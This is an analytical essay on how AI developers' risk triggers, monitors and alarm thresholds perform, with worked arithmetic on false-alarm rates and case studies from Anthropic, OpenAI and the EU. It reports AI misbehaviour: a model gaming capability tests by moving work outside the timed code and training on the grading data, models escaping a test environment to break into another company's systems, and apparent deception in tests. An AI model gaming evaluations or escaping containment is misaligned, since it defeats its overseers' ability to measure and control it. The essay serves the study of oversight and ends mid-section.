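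Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, based on interviews with the people who had made the advances. These interviews were its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to share. It also reported that early claims of major discoveries by the model had proved overstated on closer inspection, often because the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified.

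Another reason was that a slope measures past progress. Any acceleration up to April would have come from the models that helped to build Mythos Preview, while its own contribution would appear only in later models. This is true of every slope reading, so if it were enough to dismiss an alarm, the slope ratio could never trigger one in time to be useful. It is a better reason to ask whether the previous models had already crossed the threshold.

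The remaining reason was about productivity: staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic calculated that progress would double only if that figure were roughly ten times larger. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a 40-fold gain that doubles progress implies an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain then speeds up progress by about 30%. With an exponent of 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double it. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how far computing power limits research, which outsiders can't check from the card.

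The survey behind the fourfold figure is also weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey of model use in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that earlier work had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

### Was Opus 4.7 a second reading?

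Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, the company extended the trend line through Opus 4.6 and found Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above it, within the normal error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line. A rule that required two extreme readings in a row would have reset its count to zero after Opus 4.7, and people would naturally have concluded that Mythos Preview's jump in April was a fluke.

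That would have been too hasty. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it didn't advance the frontier and wasn't included in the slope ratio. Anthropic had also given its staff an early version of Mythos Preview only on 24 February, about seven weeks before it announced Opus 4.7, so Mythos Preview had little time to speed up the new model's development. Opus 4.7 was not an independent check on the measurement, because Anthropic scored both models on the same scale and compared them with the same line. Its score was weak evidence that progress across Anthropic's whole range of models had sped up less than progress in its best model, and it provided little information about the frontier.

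A rule requiring consecutive extreme readings would need to specify in advance which models count. If every release counts, a developer can break the sequence, even unintentionally, by releasing a smaller model between two large ones. If only frontier models count, readings are less frequent and it takes longer to collect enough of them.

A persistence rule also needs to distinguish a higher level from a faster rate. If Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and later frontier models improved at the old rate, they would all still lie 5.8 points above the old line. Three in a row above it would then be evidence of only one jump. A persistence rule for acceleration should count successive gains, or refit the line, instead of counting models above a trend that ended in April.

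Acceleration can also persist for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to past results and checking which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. More readings would have made the acceleration more certain, but they would not have been evidence that automated research caused it.

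### From August to November

Later assessments did not give a clear series of consecutive readings above 2, which the rule would require. The five figures below are based on different models and break points, so they do not all measure the same thing.

| Assessment in 2026 | Estimated speed-up over the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview card, April | 1.86 to 4.3 times |
| Anthropic's risk report, August | Less than 2 times |
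| Opus 5.5 card, September | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's Haiku card | About 1.7 times |
| METR's assessment, November | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

The August figure was closer to the threshold than it appeared. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

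thezvi notes that adding unreleased internal models raises the ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue for a single step at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate, but thezvi considers this argument untenable once the internal models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's comparison put the break at October 2025 and covered three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

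According to The Indian Express, staff with access to the most capable internal model now estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic's April calculation implies an exponent of 0.19, at which that productivity gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.6. This only roughly agrees with METR's estimate, and such self-reports are unreliable, but both estimates had moved towards 2 since the spring.

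Anthropic then used a forecast to conclude that it had met its threshold. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and amended the registration statement for its planned share sale the next day. Zinner quotes the amendment as stating that Anthropic had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two judgements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's rate of progress.

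A rule that required two or three measured ratios above 2 would still not have triggered. In a feedback loop, waiting for more readings could allow a lot of progress before the rule triggers. If frontier models arrive every two months, the third extreme reading comes four months after the first, and by then a developer moving at double speed has made eight months of progress at the old rate. The first reading is also late, because the research that produced a model comes before its scores. Zinner reports that by 2 November Anthropic had acknowledged in its prospectus that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

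Firing on expectation avoids that delay but makes the decision much harder to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. He also promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

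The planned response makes an early alarm easier to defend. At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, complete logs of critical AI development work, systematic checks on its models' behaviour, and externally reviewed reports on all of these, but it does not promise to halt development. If the alarm is false, the company will have spent money on precautions it would probably need later anyway. If the planned response were a halt, it would be reasonable to require more evidence before raising the alarm.

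### OpenAI's sustained speed-up

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes persistence in the definition of one of its thresholds. Under the April 2025 text, which OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting, a model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement in two ways. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is to be a superhuman research scientist. The second, a lagging indicator, is to bring about a full generation of model improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. At that pace, the step from o1 to o3, OpenAI's example of a generation, would take about four weeks.

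OpenAI's lagging indicator effectively requires several extreme readings in a row. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would need to see about three consecutive generations at five times the old speed. That would make a fluke unlikely, but by the time the condition was met, OpenAI would have made about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. Anthropic's threshold is double speed, and it doesn't require consecutive readings.

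Some of this difference is reasonable, because reaching OpenAI's Critical level can halt development. The leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, also lets OpenAI act before the months have passed. But the framework doesn't give a test for that indicator, so the only numerical part of the trigger is the one that fires late.

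## Checking how often a trigger would have fired before adopting it

A developer can find many of the faults in a proposed trigger by applying it to old test results and logs before it can stop anything. The check has six steps.

1. Write the rule down completely, including the indicator, the threshold, any persistence requirement, the response, and what counts as one reading. If the rule uses a baseline, say which models it comes from, as Anthropic does with its three model generations. Two people who apply the rule to the same data should get the same alarms.
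2. Apply the rule to past models or stored logs to get its historical firing rate.
3. Apply it to cases that people have examined and judged harmless, which gives a false alarm rate, and to planted dangerous cases, which gives a detection rate.
4. Run it live for a period with the response switched off. Someone should still read the alarms, in case one is real.
5. Multiply the firing rate by the number of readings expected in a year, then by the work or delay that each alarm causes.
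6. Revise or reject the rule if it fires on nearly everything, or if nothing could have set it off.

The third step needs both kinds of case. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that read a model's internal activity to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One monitor ranked a harmful attempt above a harmless one about 92% of the time, but when its threshold was set to allow false alarms on 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks that included a harmful attempt.

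*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a partial check of this kind. Before restoring internal access to a model that could work alone for long periods, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, with a new monitor and other safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Replays are imperfect because the model may not misbehave the second time. OpenAI had also built the safeguards in response to failures like these, so the replay couldn't show how well they would catch new kinds.

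### The alarm budget

A company with a million agent runs a day and a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.01% will get 100 false alarms a day. If each takes 30 minutes to investigate, that is 50 hours of work a day, or about 18,000 hours a year. At 1,700 working hours per person, the company needs 11 full-time reviewers.

A deadline requires more staff. If someone must start on every alarm as soon as it arrives, an average of about two investigations will be under way at any moment. But if alarms arrive at random, there will be more than two about a third of the time. To have enough people on duty 98% of the time, the company needs five reviewers around the clock, which takes about 26 full-time staff. Real alarms probably come in clusters, because one fault can affect many runs, and that would require even more staff.

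The company can also start from the staff it has. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that review capacity determines the false alarm rate a company can handle, and that the company can then set the threshold using scores from harmless runs alone. Three reviewers who can each handle 12 alarms a day can review 36 in total, which allows a false alarm rate of 0.0036% on a million harmless runs a day. Some monitors cannot achieve such a low rate at any threshold. If 0.1% of harmless runs get the highest possible score, any threshold low enough to trigger alarms will have a false alarm rate of at least 0.1%.

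*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and deciding in advance what happens when alarms exceed it. The company could slow the agents down, pause the less important ones, or add reviewers.

Low false alarm rates are also hard to establish. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among independent harmless cases, so that only a higher score fires the trigger, the arithmetic is the same as for a series of clean runs. Gao calculates that the developer needs 59 harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is no higher than 5%. For a limit of 0.01%, it needs about 30,000. One of Gao's experiments had only 23, too few even for a limit of 10%, so the procedure set no threshold. The resulting monitor could not fire, and Gao did not count its lack of false alarms as a success.

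The budget also depends on what the developer counts as a reading. If 0.01% is the false alarm rate for each action and a run contains 100 actions, about 1% of harmless runs will set off an alarm, assuming the errors are independent. The company would then get nearly 10,000 alarms a day instead of 100.

### Published alert volumes

Developers have published few of the figures needed to do this arithmetic for a real monitor. Anthropic has published some, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) brings together. Automated monitors on the company's most-used internal platform flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two per thousand. After automated filtering and summarising, people review about 50 of them.

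Those figures give a firing rate of 0.1% to 0.2%. If real misbehaviour is rare, the false alarm rate must be almost as high. Even if one flag in ten were real, the false alarm rate would still be at least 0.09%. Reading every flag, at 30 minutes each, would take 50,000 hours a week, which would require 1,250 people working 40 hours each.

People therefore see about one flag in 2,000, so the monitor's value depends heavily on the automatic filter that chooses which ones. Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated the summarising and human review steps. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the people. US airport security similarly projects fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. Such tests probably overstate real detection rates, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

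### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a monitoring rule under which an alert can halt work on the company's most capable models. OpenAI says classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to a series of increasingly powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting concerning activity.

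If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It also covers all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

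Under this rule, anyone who wants the work to continue has to prove that the alert is false. The number of unnecessary pauses therefore depends on both how often the monitor is wrong and how quickly people can clear an alert. If there are ten false alerts a week and responders clear 80% of them in time, the other two will cause unnecessary pauses. A developer could estimate that percentage before adopting such a rule by giving responders old alerts and timing them. OpenAI's announcement included no alert counts or false alarm rate, though OpenAI warns customers who use its monitoring that the monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

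The procedure had a real test on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited internet access. According to the account Pistillo and colleagues quote, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the delay became public while US lawmakers were pushing for AI kill switches. If the alert was in the highest-priority class, the 30 minutes ran out about two hours before the run stopped. The monitor worked, but the response was slow. Running the monitor on old logs would not have revealed this problem, though a drill might have.

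OpenAI told Congress on 2 September that it wanted monitoring that could automatically shut down activity in serious enough cases, according to Digital Trends. By November, its training work stopped automatically if a model reached the internet. An automatic halt avoids the delay of waiting for a person, but nobody can dismiss a false alarm before the work stops. A developer should therefore want a longer trial with the response switched off before adopting an automatic halt.

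### What a short record leaves open

A monitor produces enough readings for a short trial to be useful. If it checks a million runs a day and has a false alarm rate of 0.01%, a week's trial gives about 700 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 7% of its value. By contrast, a capability test may have only eight past models to run on.

If a trigger fires on none of those eight models, the 95% upper bound on its firing rate is

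1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31%

The rule of three would give 38%, but it is too rough for such a small record. The table shows how often a trigger could still fire after never firing in records of various lengths, assuming that models are independent and that six new ones appear each year.

| Past models without an alarm | Highest plausible firing rate per model | Chance of an alarm within a year at that rate |
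|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 99% |
| 8 | 31% | 89% |
| 20 | 14% | 59% |
| 59 | 5% | 26% |

A trigger that did not fire on any of eight models could therefore still fire about twice a year. One alarm among the eight would be compatible with any firing rate from under 1% to 47%. If each false alarm delayed a release at a cost of $250 million, the expected annual cost for six models could be less than $10 million or as much as $700 million.

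### Choosing the line after seeing the data

Even this weak evidence is worth less if the developer looked at the eight scores before choosing the line. If it put the line just above the highest score, the trigger would not have fired on any of the eight models, but only because the developer chose the line that way. Even if models were not improving at all, the next model would have a one in nine chance of beating all eight scores, and there would be a 43% chance that at least one of the next six models did.

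A developer who tunes a trigger to past results risks overfitting, which means tailoring the rule to accidents in the data that won't recur. The risk grows with the number of rules the developer tries. Suppose experts have sorted eight past models into those that should have set off an alarm and those that shouldn't. A worthless rule that fires at random half the time has a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight judgements. With ten thresholds, five tests and four persistence requirements, the developer has 200 rules to try. If they were all worthless and independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one matched perfectly. Real variants overlap, so the chance would be lower, but a perfect match would still be poor evidence that a rule works.

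The usual remedy is a held-out period. The developer chooses the rule using older data and tests it once on newer data that nobody consulted when choosing it. Splitting the data by date is better than splitting it at random, because the rule will have to work on models newer than the ones used to design it.

A rule can pass that test and still fail later because of drift, which is a change in the models or the work they do. In Gao's test, two monitors with thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new data, though Gao considered the test too small to be conclusive. If the false alarm rate doubled in the earlier example, the company would need 22 reviewers instead of 11.

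Recalibration, which means resetting the threshold using recent data, can correct for drift in harmless work, but it can also hide danger. Suppose a company keeps its alarms at 100 a day by raising the threshold whenever the number goes up. If a new model misbehaves ten times as often, the company will raise the threshold until the extra alarms disappear. It should recalibrate only on runs that people have examined and found harmless. The threshold on a capability test represents a level of danger, so the company shouldn't move it just because more models cross it.

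Fixing the revision dates in advance also helps. If a developer can change a threshold only every six months, it can't do so in the week that a valuable model crosses it.

### CENTRY

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that updates its estimate of risk continually instead of at fixed dates. It predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings, measures how far the actual interaction differs, and infers whether the data, the hardware or the model best explains the difference. It uses these inferences to update a risk rating for each of the three, and restricts how the AI uses each component according to its rating.

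The framework separates fast changes in behaviour from slow changes in the underlying risk, so an hour of unusual behaviour doesn't have to be treated as a lasting deterioration. Banerjee and Raju also derive results for the probability of a false alarm and the delay before detection, which a developer would otherwise have to estimate from past data.

These guarantees hold only under the assumptions stated for each result, and the framework itself depends on many others. CENTRY defines risk as expected harm but can't observe that harm or its probability, so it infers risk from behaviour, starting from prior ratings of each component. It treats total risk as roughly the sum of the three parts, and Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not show which part is responsible. They call the three-part version a deliberately restricted first approximation, since it leaves out human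 oversight and outside tools unless someone adds them. A developer would still have to test CENTRY on logs of harmless runs, because its false alarm rate is derived from a model of the system that could be wrong.

### The Sahm rule

Economists have more experience of testing a trigger on past data. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, proposed a rule for sending automatic payments to households when a recession begins. It fires when

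average unemployment rate over the latest three months − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 percentage points

The three-month average stops a single odd month from setting off the payments.

When Sahm proposed the rule, it would have fired during all six US recessions that had begun since 1970, with no clear false alarm between them. It would have performed less well on older data, firing in November 1959, about five months before a recession began. The record covers hundreds of months but only a handful of recessions, so catching six out of six is compatible with a detection rate as low as 61%. Sahm also already knew about those six recessions when she chose the rule.

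Its performance since 2019 is a fairer test. The rule fired correctly in the pandemic recession of 2020. It fired again when the government published July 2024's unemployment rate of 4.3%, which brought the three-month average to 4.13%, up 0.53 points from a low of 3.6%. No recession followed. The economy kept growing for the rest of the year, and by October the increase was back below half a point. Two firings, one of them a false alarm, are too few to estimate the long-run share of false alarms precisely. It could be anywhere from 3% to 97%.

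Sahm herself doubted in 2024 that a recession had begun. Unemployment can rise because people lose their jobs or because more people start looking for work. Immigration had recently added many job seekers, so the same rise in unemployment was weaker evidence of a recession than before. The meaning of the indicator had changed, and a longer record from before the change would not have corrected for that.

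It is also possible that the response to a weakening job market prevented a recession. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates by half a percentage point in September 2024, though such cuts usually take more than a few months to have much effect. The same doubt will arise whenever an AI developer responds to an alarm and no disaster follows.

### Retroactive if-then commitments

Some people think AI systems have already met triggers that developers would have set several years ago. Under a proposal for "retroactive if-then commitments", developers would act as if they had set those triggers and adopt the safeguards they would have promised then. A trigger written in 2020 might have required a pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done both, at least in tests. On this view, companies should stop development until safety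 researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

If those imagined triggers were sound, developers have ignored real warnings. People get used to behaviour that would have shocked them a few years earlier, and writing triggers in advance is supposed to protect against this. An incident in July 2026 gives the argument some support. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to their test. Apparent deception in earlier tests may have been a useful warning of such behaviour.

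The other explanation is that the triggers were badly specified. "Appears to deceive people" doesn't include a test, a rate or a threshold. If a model appeared to deceive someone once in ten million conversations, a company with ten million conversations a day would expect to see it about once a day. Almost any widely used model would eventually set off such a trigger, so an alarm would do little to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

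According to the proposal, developers should act when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if models haven't strictly met every condition. That is a reasonable argument for a low threshold, but counting near misses as alarms lowers the threshold after the results are known, which is overfitting in the opposite direction. Anyone who makes up a trigger today that could have been set in 2020 also knows which triggers models have since met, and can leave out the fears that never came true. It would be fairer to collect the triggers people wrote down at the time and count all of them.

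The imagined trigger was too vague to justify a halt, but it would have been a good reason to escalate. After the first credible case of a model pretending to share its developers' aims, the developers should have measured how often this happened and under what conditions. They could then have replaced the trigger with one that specified a test and a rate, and checked it against the models they already had.

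## Triggers that always fired and triggers that never fired

Some triggers have been in force long enough to have a track record. Several fired on every new frontier model, and others apparently never fired. In either case, the fault may lie in the threshold, the indicator, the detector that measures it, or the response.

### Biology tests that every new model passes

By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly and easily. When it announced version 3 of its policy, Anthropic said it could no longer use these tests to argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

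Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on a set of virology questions with images, above the threshold of 22.1%, which was the human experts' average. It also passed the lower thresholds on all six tasks in a computational biology set, which no earlier Claude model had done. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) noted that all the company's models exceeded the experts' score on the virology questions and that the company now reported the figure only to show the trend.

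The problem here is mainly the indicator. Anthropic could raise the threshold from 22% to 60%, but a higher score on multiple-choice questions still wouldn't show that a model could guide an amateur through laboratory work. Better indicators take longer to measure. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial but called the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

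One of the slower tests is a trial in which biologists with PhDs use a model to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Graders check each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important sign of growing capability. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic lowered the threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and consultation with experts.

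| Model that the biologists used | Average critical failures | Old line (below 4.5) | New line (below 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | Silent | Silent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | Silent | Silent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | Silent | Silent |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | Fires | Silent |

The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, but two months later it decided the result for Mythos Preview. The new threshold is easier to defend on its merits, because a protocol with four fatal errors doesn't work. But Anthropic chose it after seeing the average fall from 8.4 to 5.6, and critics can reasonably ask whether it would have changed the threshold if models had not been approaching the old one. The company published both thresholds and its reasons for the change, so anyone can apply either one.

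The results are also hard to compare because participants had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with the two later models, which could explain some of the differences. With results this close to the threshold, a sensible compromise would have been to keep the old threshold as a prompt for closer review and use the new one for heavier requirements.

### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

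The clearest case of a capability trigger leading to action came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content as it appears and stronger protection against theft of the model.

Participants in a trial had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic reports that the control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, give or take 13 points. Taken at face value, that is 2.53 times the control group's score, below the threshold of 2.8 times.

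But a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, well within the margin of error. Anthropic adopted the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In effect, the trigger fired because proof of safety was missing. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 42%, Anthropic considered the evidence good enough to leave the lighter safeguards in place.

Nobody knows whether it was a false alarm. All the participants made critical errors, and Anthropic says it is still significantly uncertain how much risk Opus 4 and its successors pose. The decision was easier because Anthropic could adopt the safeguards at what it later described as a reasonable cost to the company.

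Since then, Anthropic has required the same safeguards for every model at least as generally capable as Opus 4, and has reserved the expensive trials for weaker models whose status is in doubt. The trigger therefore fires for every new frontier model by design. This seems a good use of the testing budget, because another trial on a stronger model would probably not have changed the decision.

### An eleven-month gap in the filters

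Correctly deciding to add safeguards is not enough if they don't cover all the uses they should. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its biology classifiers, which filter for dangerous content. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, the gap lasted eleven months without Anthropic noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of affected chats at 133 million.

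For those chats, the filters had a detection rate of zero.

Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything that people had typed during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

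That is reassuring, but the sample was smallest for red-teaming, where misuse was most plausible. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its contractors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Finding no harm in thirty red-teaming transcripts is compatible with a misuse rate of nearly 10% among all of them. The red-teaming transcripts could also have provided a better check on the search. If Anthropic knew how many contained harmful requests, it could calculate a detection rate from the share of those that Sonnet 5 flagged.

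A planted request sent through the contractors' system each week would probably have revealed the gap within days.

### Tests of automated AI research

Anthropic had a separate set of tasks to show that its models could not yet do AI research by themselves. It estimated how many hours a human expert would need to reach certain scores, and used some of those scores as thresholds. Anthropic published the following comparison in the Mythos Preview system card.

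| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 252 times | 190 times | 399 times | 300 times (40 hours) |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Speeding up the training of a small model | 17 times | 34 times | 52 times | 4 times (4 to 8 hours) |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 (4 hours) |
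| Writing a compiler for a new language | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% (40 hours) |
| Small research projects | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

Opus 4.6 had already saturated most of these tests, and Anthropic said they no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the danger. Mythos Preview then passed five of the six thresholds in the table. The text of its system card says it exceeded the top human thresholds on every task, but the table shows it did not reach the compiler threshold.

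Despite that one failure, the tests no longer served their purpose, which was to show that a model lacked abilities it would need for research. A model that does several days' worth of expert work on some tasks plainly has many of those abilities. But passing the tests doesn't show that it can manage a project for weeks, decide which questions are worth asking, or notice that an earlier result was wrong. The problem is again the indicator, because making code 600 times faster instead of 300 wouldn't be much better evidence that a model can do these things.

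The scores also depended on the software around the model. Opus 4.6 made the low-level code 190 times faster under standard conditions, which was below the 40-hour line, and 427 times faster with an experimental set-up, which was above it. Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before on these tests. In one, it moved the work outside the part of the program that the test timed. In the other, it found the test data used for grading and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the invalid attempts and had people check all the best scores.

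Hacking tests became saturated too. Opus 4.6 solved almost all the challenges in Cybench, a public set, when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking ability at the time, so this result could not fire a trigger.

### Asking the staff instead

When the tests no longer helped, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical employees about Opus 4.6. It asked whether the model was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Anthropic modelled the question on the AI R&D-4 threshold, which was then in force.

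Eleven respondents thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the last five, some of whose answers seemed inconsistent with what they had said elsewhere in the survey. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

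METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this count was wrong. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

A bigger problem is that Anthropic followed up only on the answers that suggested danger. Some of the 11 people who said no may also have misread the question, and might have changed their answers if asked. A one-sided follow-up can only lower the number of positive answers. METR had no reason to think staff came under strong pressure, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

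The wording was also likely to produce low estimates. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs on ruling the next safety level in or out. The most important question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The lowest answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 49% gave the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people write any percentage.

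Sixteen people were too few for a precise estimate, even with a perfect questionnaire. If they were a random sample, the original five positive answers would be compatible with 11% to 59% of technical staff holding that view. Even zero positive answers out of 15 would be compatible with as many as 18% holding it. Anthropic had not said in advance how many positive answers would mean the model had crossed the threshold, only that it would broadly expect many of them across most parts of the company.

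Of the 18 participants in the survey for Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months' work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would also have fallen if it had talked to the respondents, but this time it did not.

The share of positive answers was therefore about the same as the original share for Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview was much more capable. The surveys had different participants and were too small to rule out a real difference, but an indicator that barely changes after a large jump in capability is not a promising basis for a trigger.

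Critics also objected to a company surveying its own employees. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who did not expect the model to be dangerous but saw clear potential for groupthink and for professional and social pressure. Staff do know things that outsiders don't, because they see the model fail at real work. They reported that Opus 4.6 struggled to revise plans after learning new information and to manage week-long tasks. Such reports are useful evidence, but it would be better if an outside organisation collected them anonymously.

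METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. So Anthropic's decision may have been right even though the trigger behind it was not working.

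Anthropic had also made the decision matter less by promising, when it released Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Opus 4.6 therefore got the kind of report that crossing the threshold would have required. Applying the response to every model is a good solution when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, as long as doing so is practical.

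Later assessments also depended on judgement, including the forecast behind November's finding of dramatic acceleration. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5.1 was well below its human researchers in ability and was speeding up research in line with current trends. Anthropic rated the risk as low.

### The EU's compute line

Training compute should be a more reliable indicator than a survey because developers can calculate it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though it can try to rebut the presumption.

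GPT-4 had probably crossed this threshold by March 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force. Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above it by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028.

The line still separates frontier models from the much larger number of small ones, which may be all lawmakers wanted. But it doesn't show which frontier models are dangerous, because almost all of them are above it. A fixed line also becomes less selective as training runs grow. If the compute used in the largest run quadruples each year, a line set at today's frontier will be at one sixty-fourth of the frontier in three years.

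A threshold set relative to the largest training run would avoid this. Kumar and Manning estimated that a threshold covering models within a factor of ten of that run would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. But a model could be dangerous without being close to the frontier. If a certain amount of compute is enough to produce a dangerous ability, it is still enough after somebody else trains a bigger model.

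Compute also misses some capable models. For a language model, training compute is roughly

6 × number of parameters in use at once × number of word fragments in the training text

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and in January 2025 R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. R1 would not have triggered the EU's threshold, although the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

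The always-firing trigger is tolerable in this case because the response is paperwork and testing, not a halt.

### The American reporting threshold

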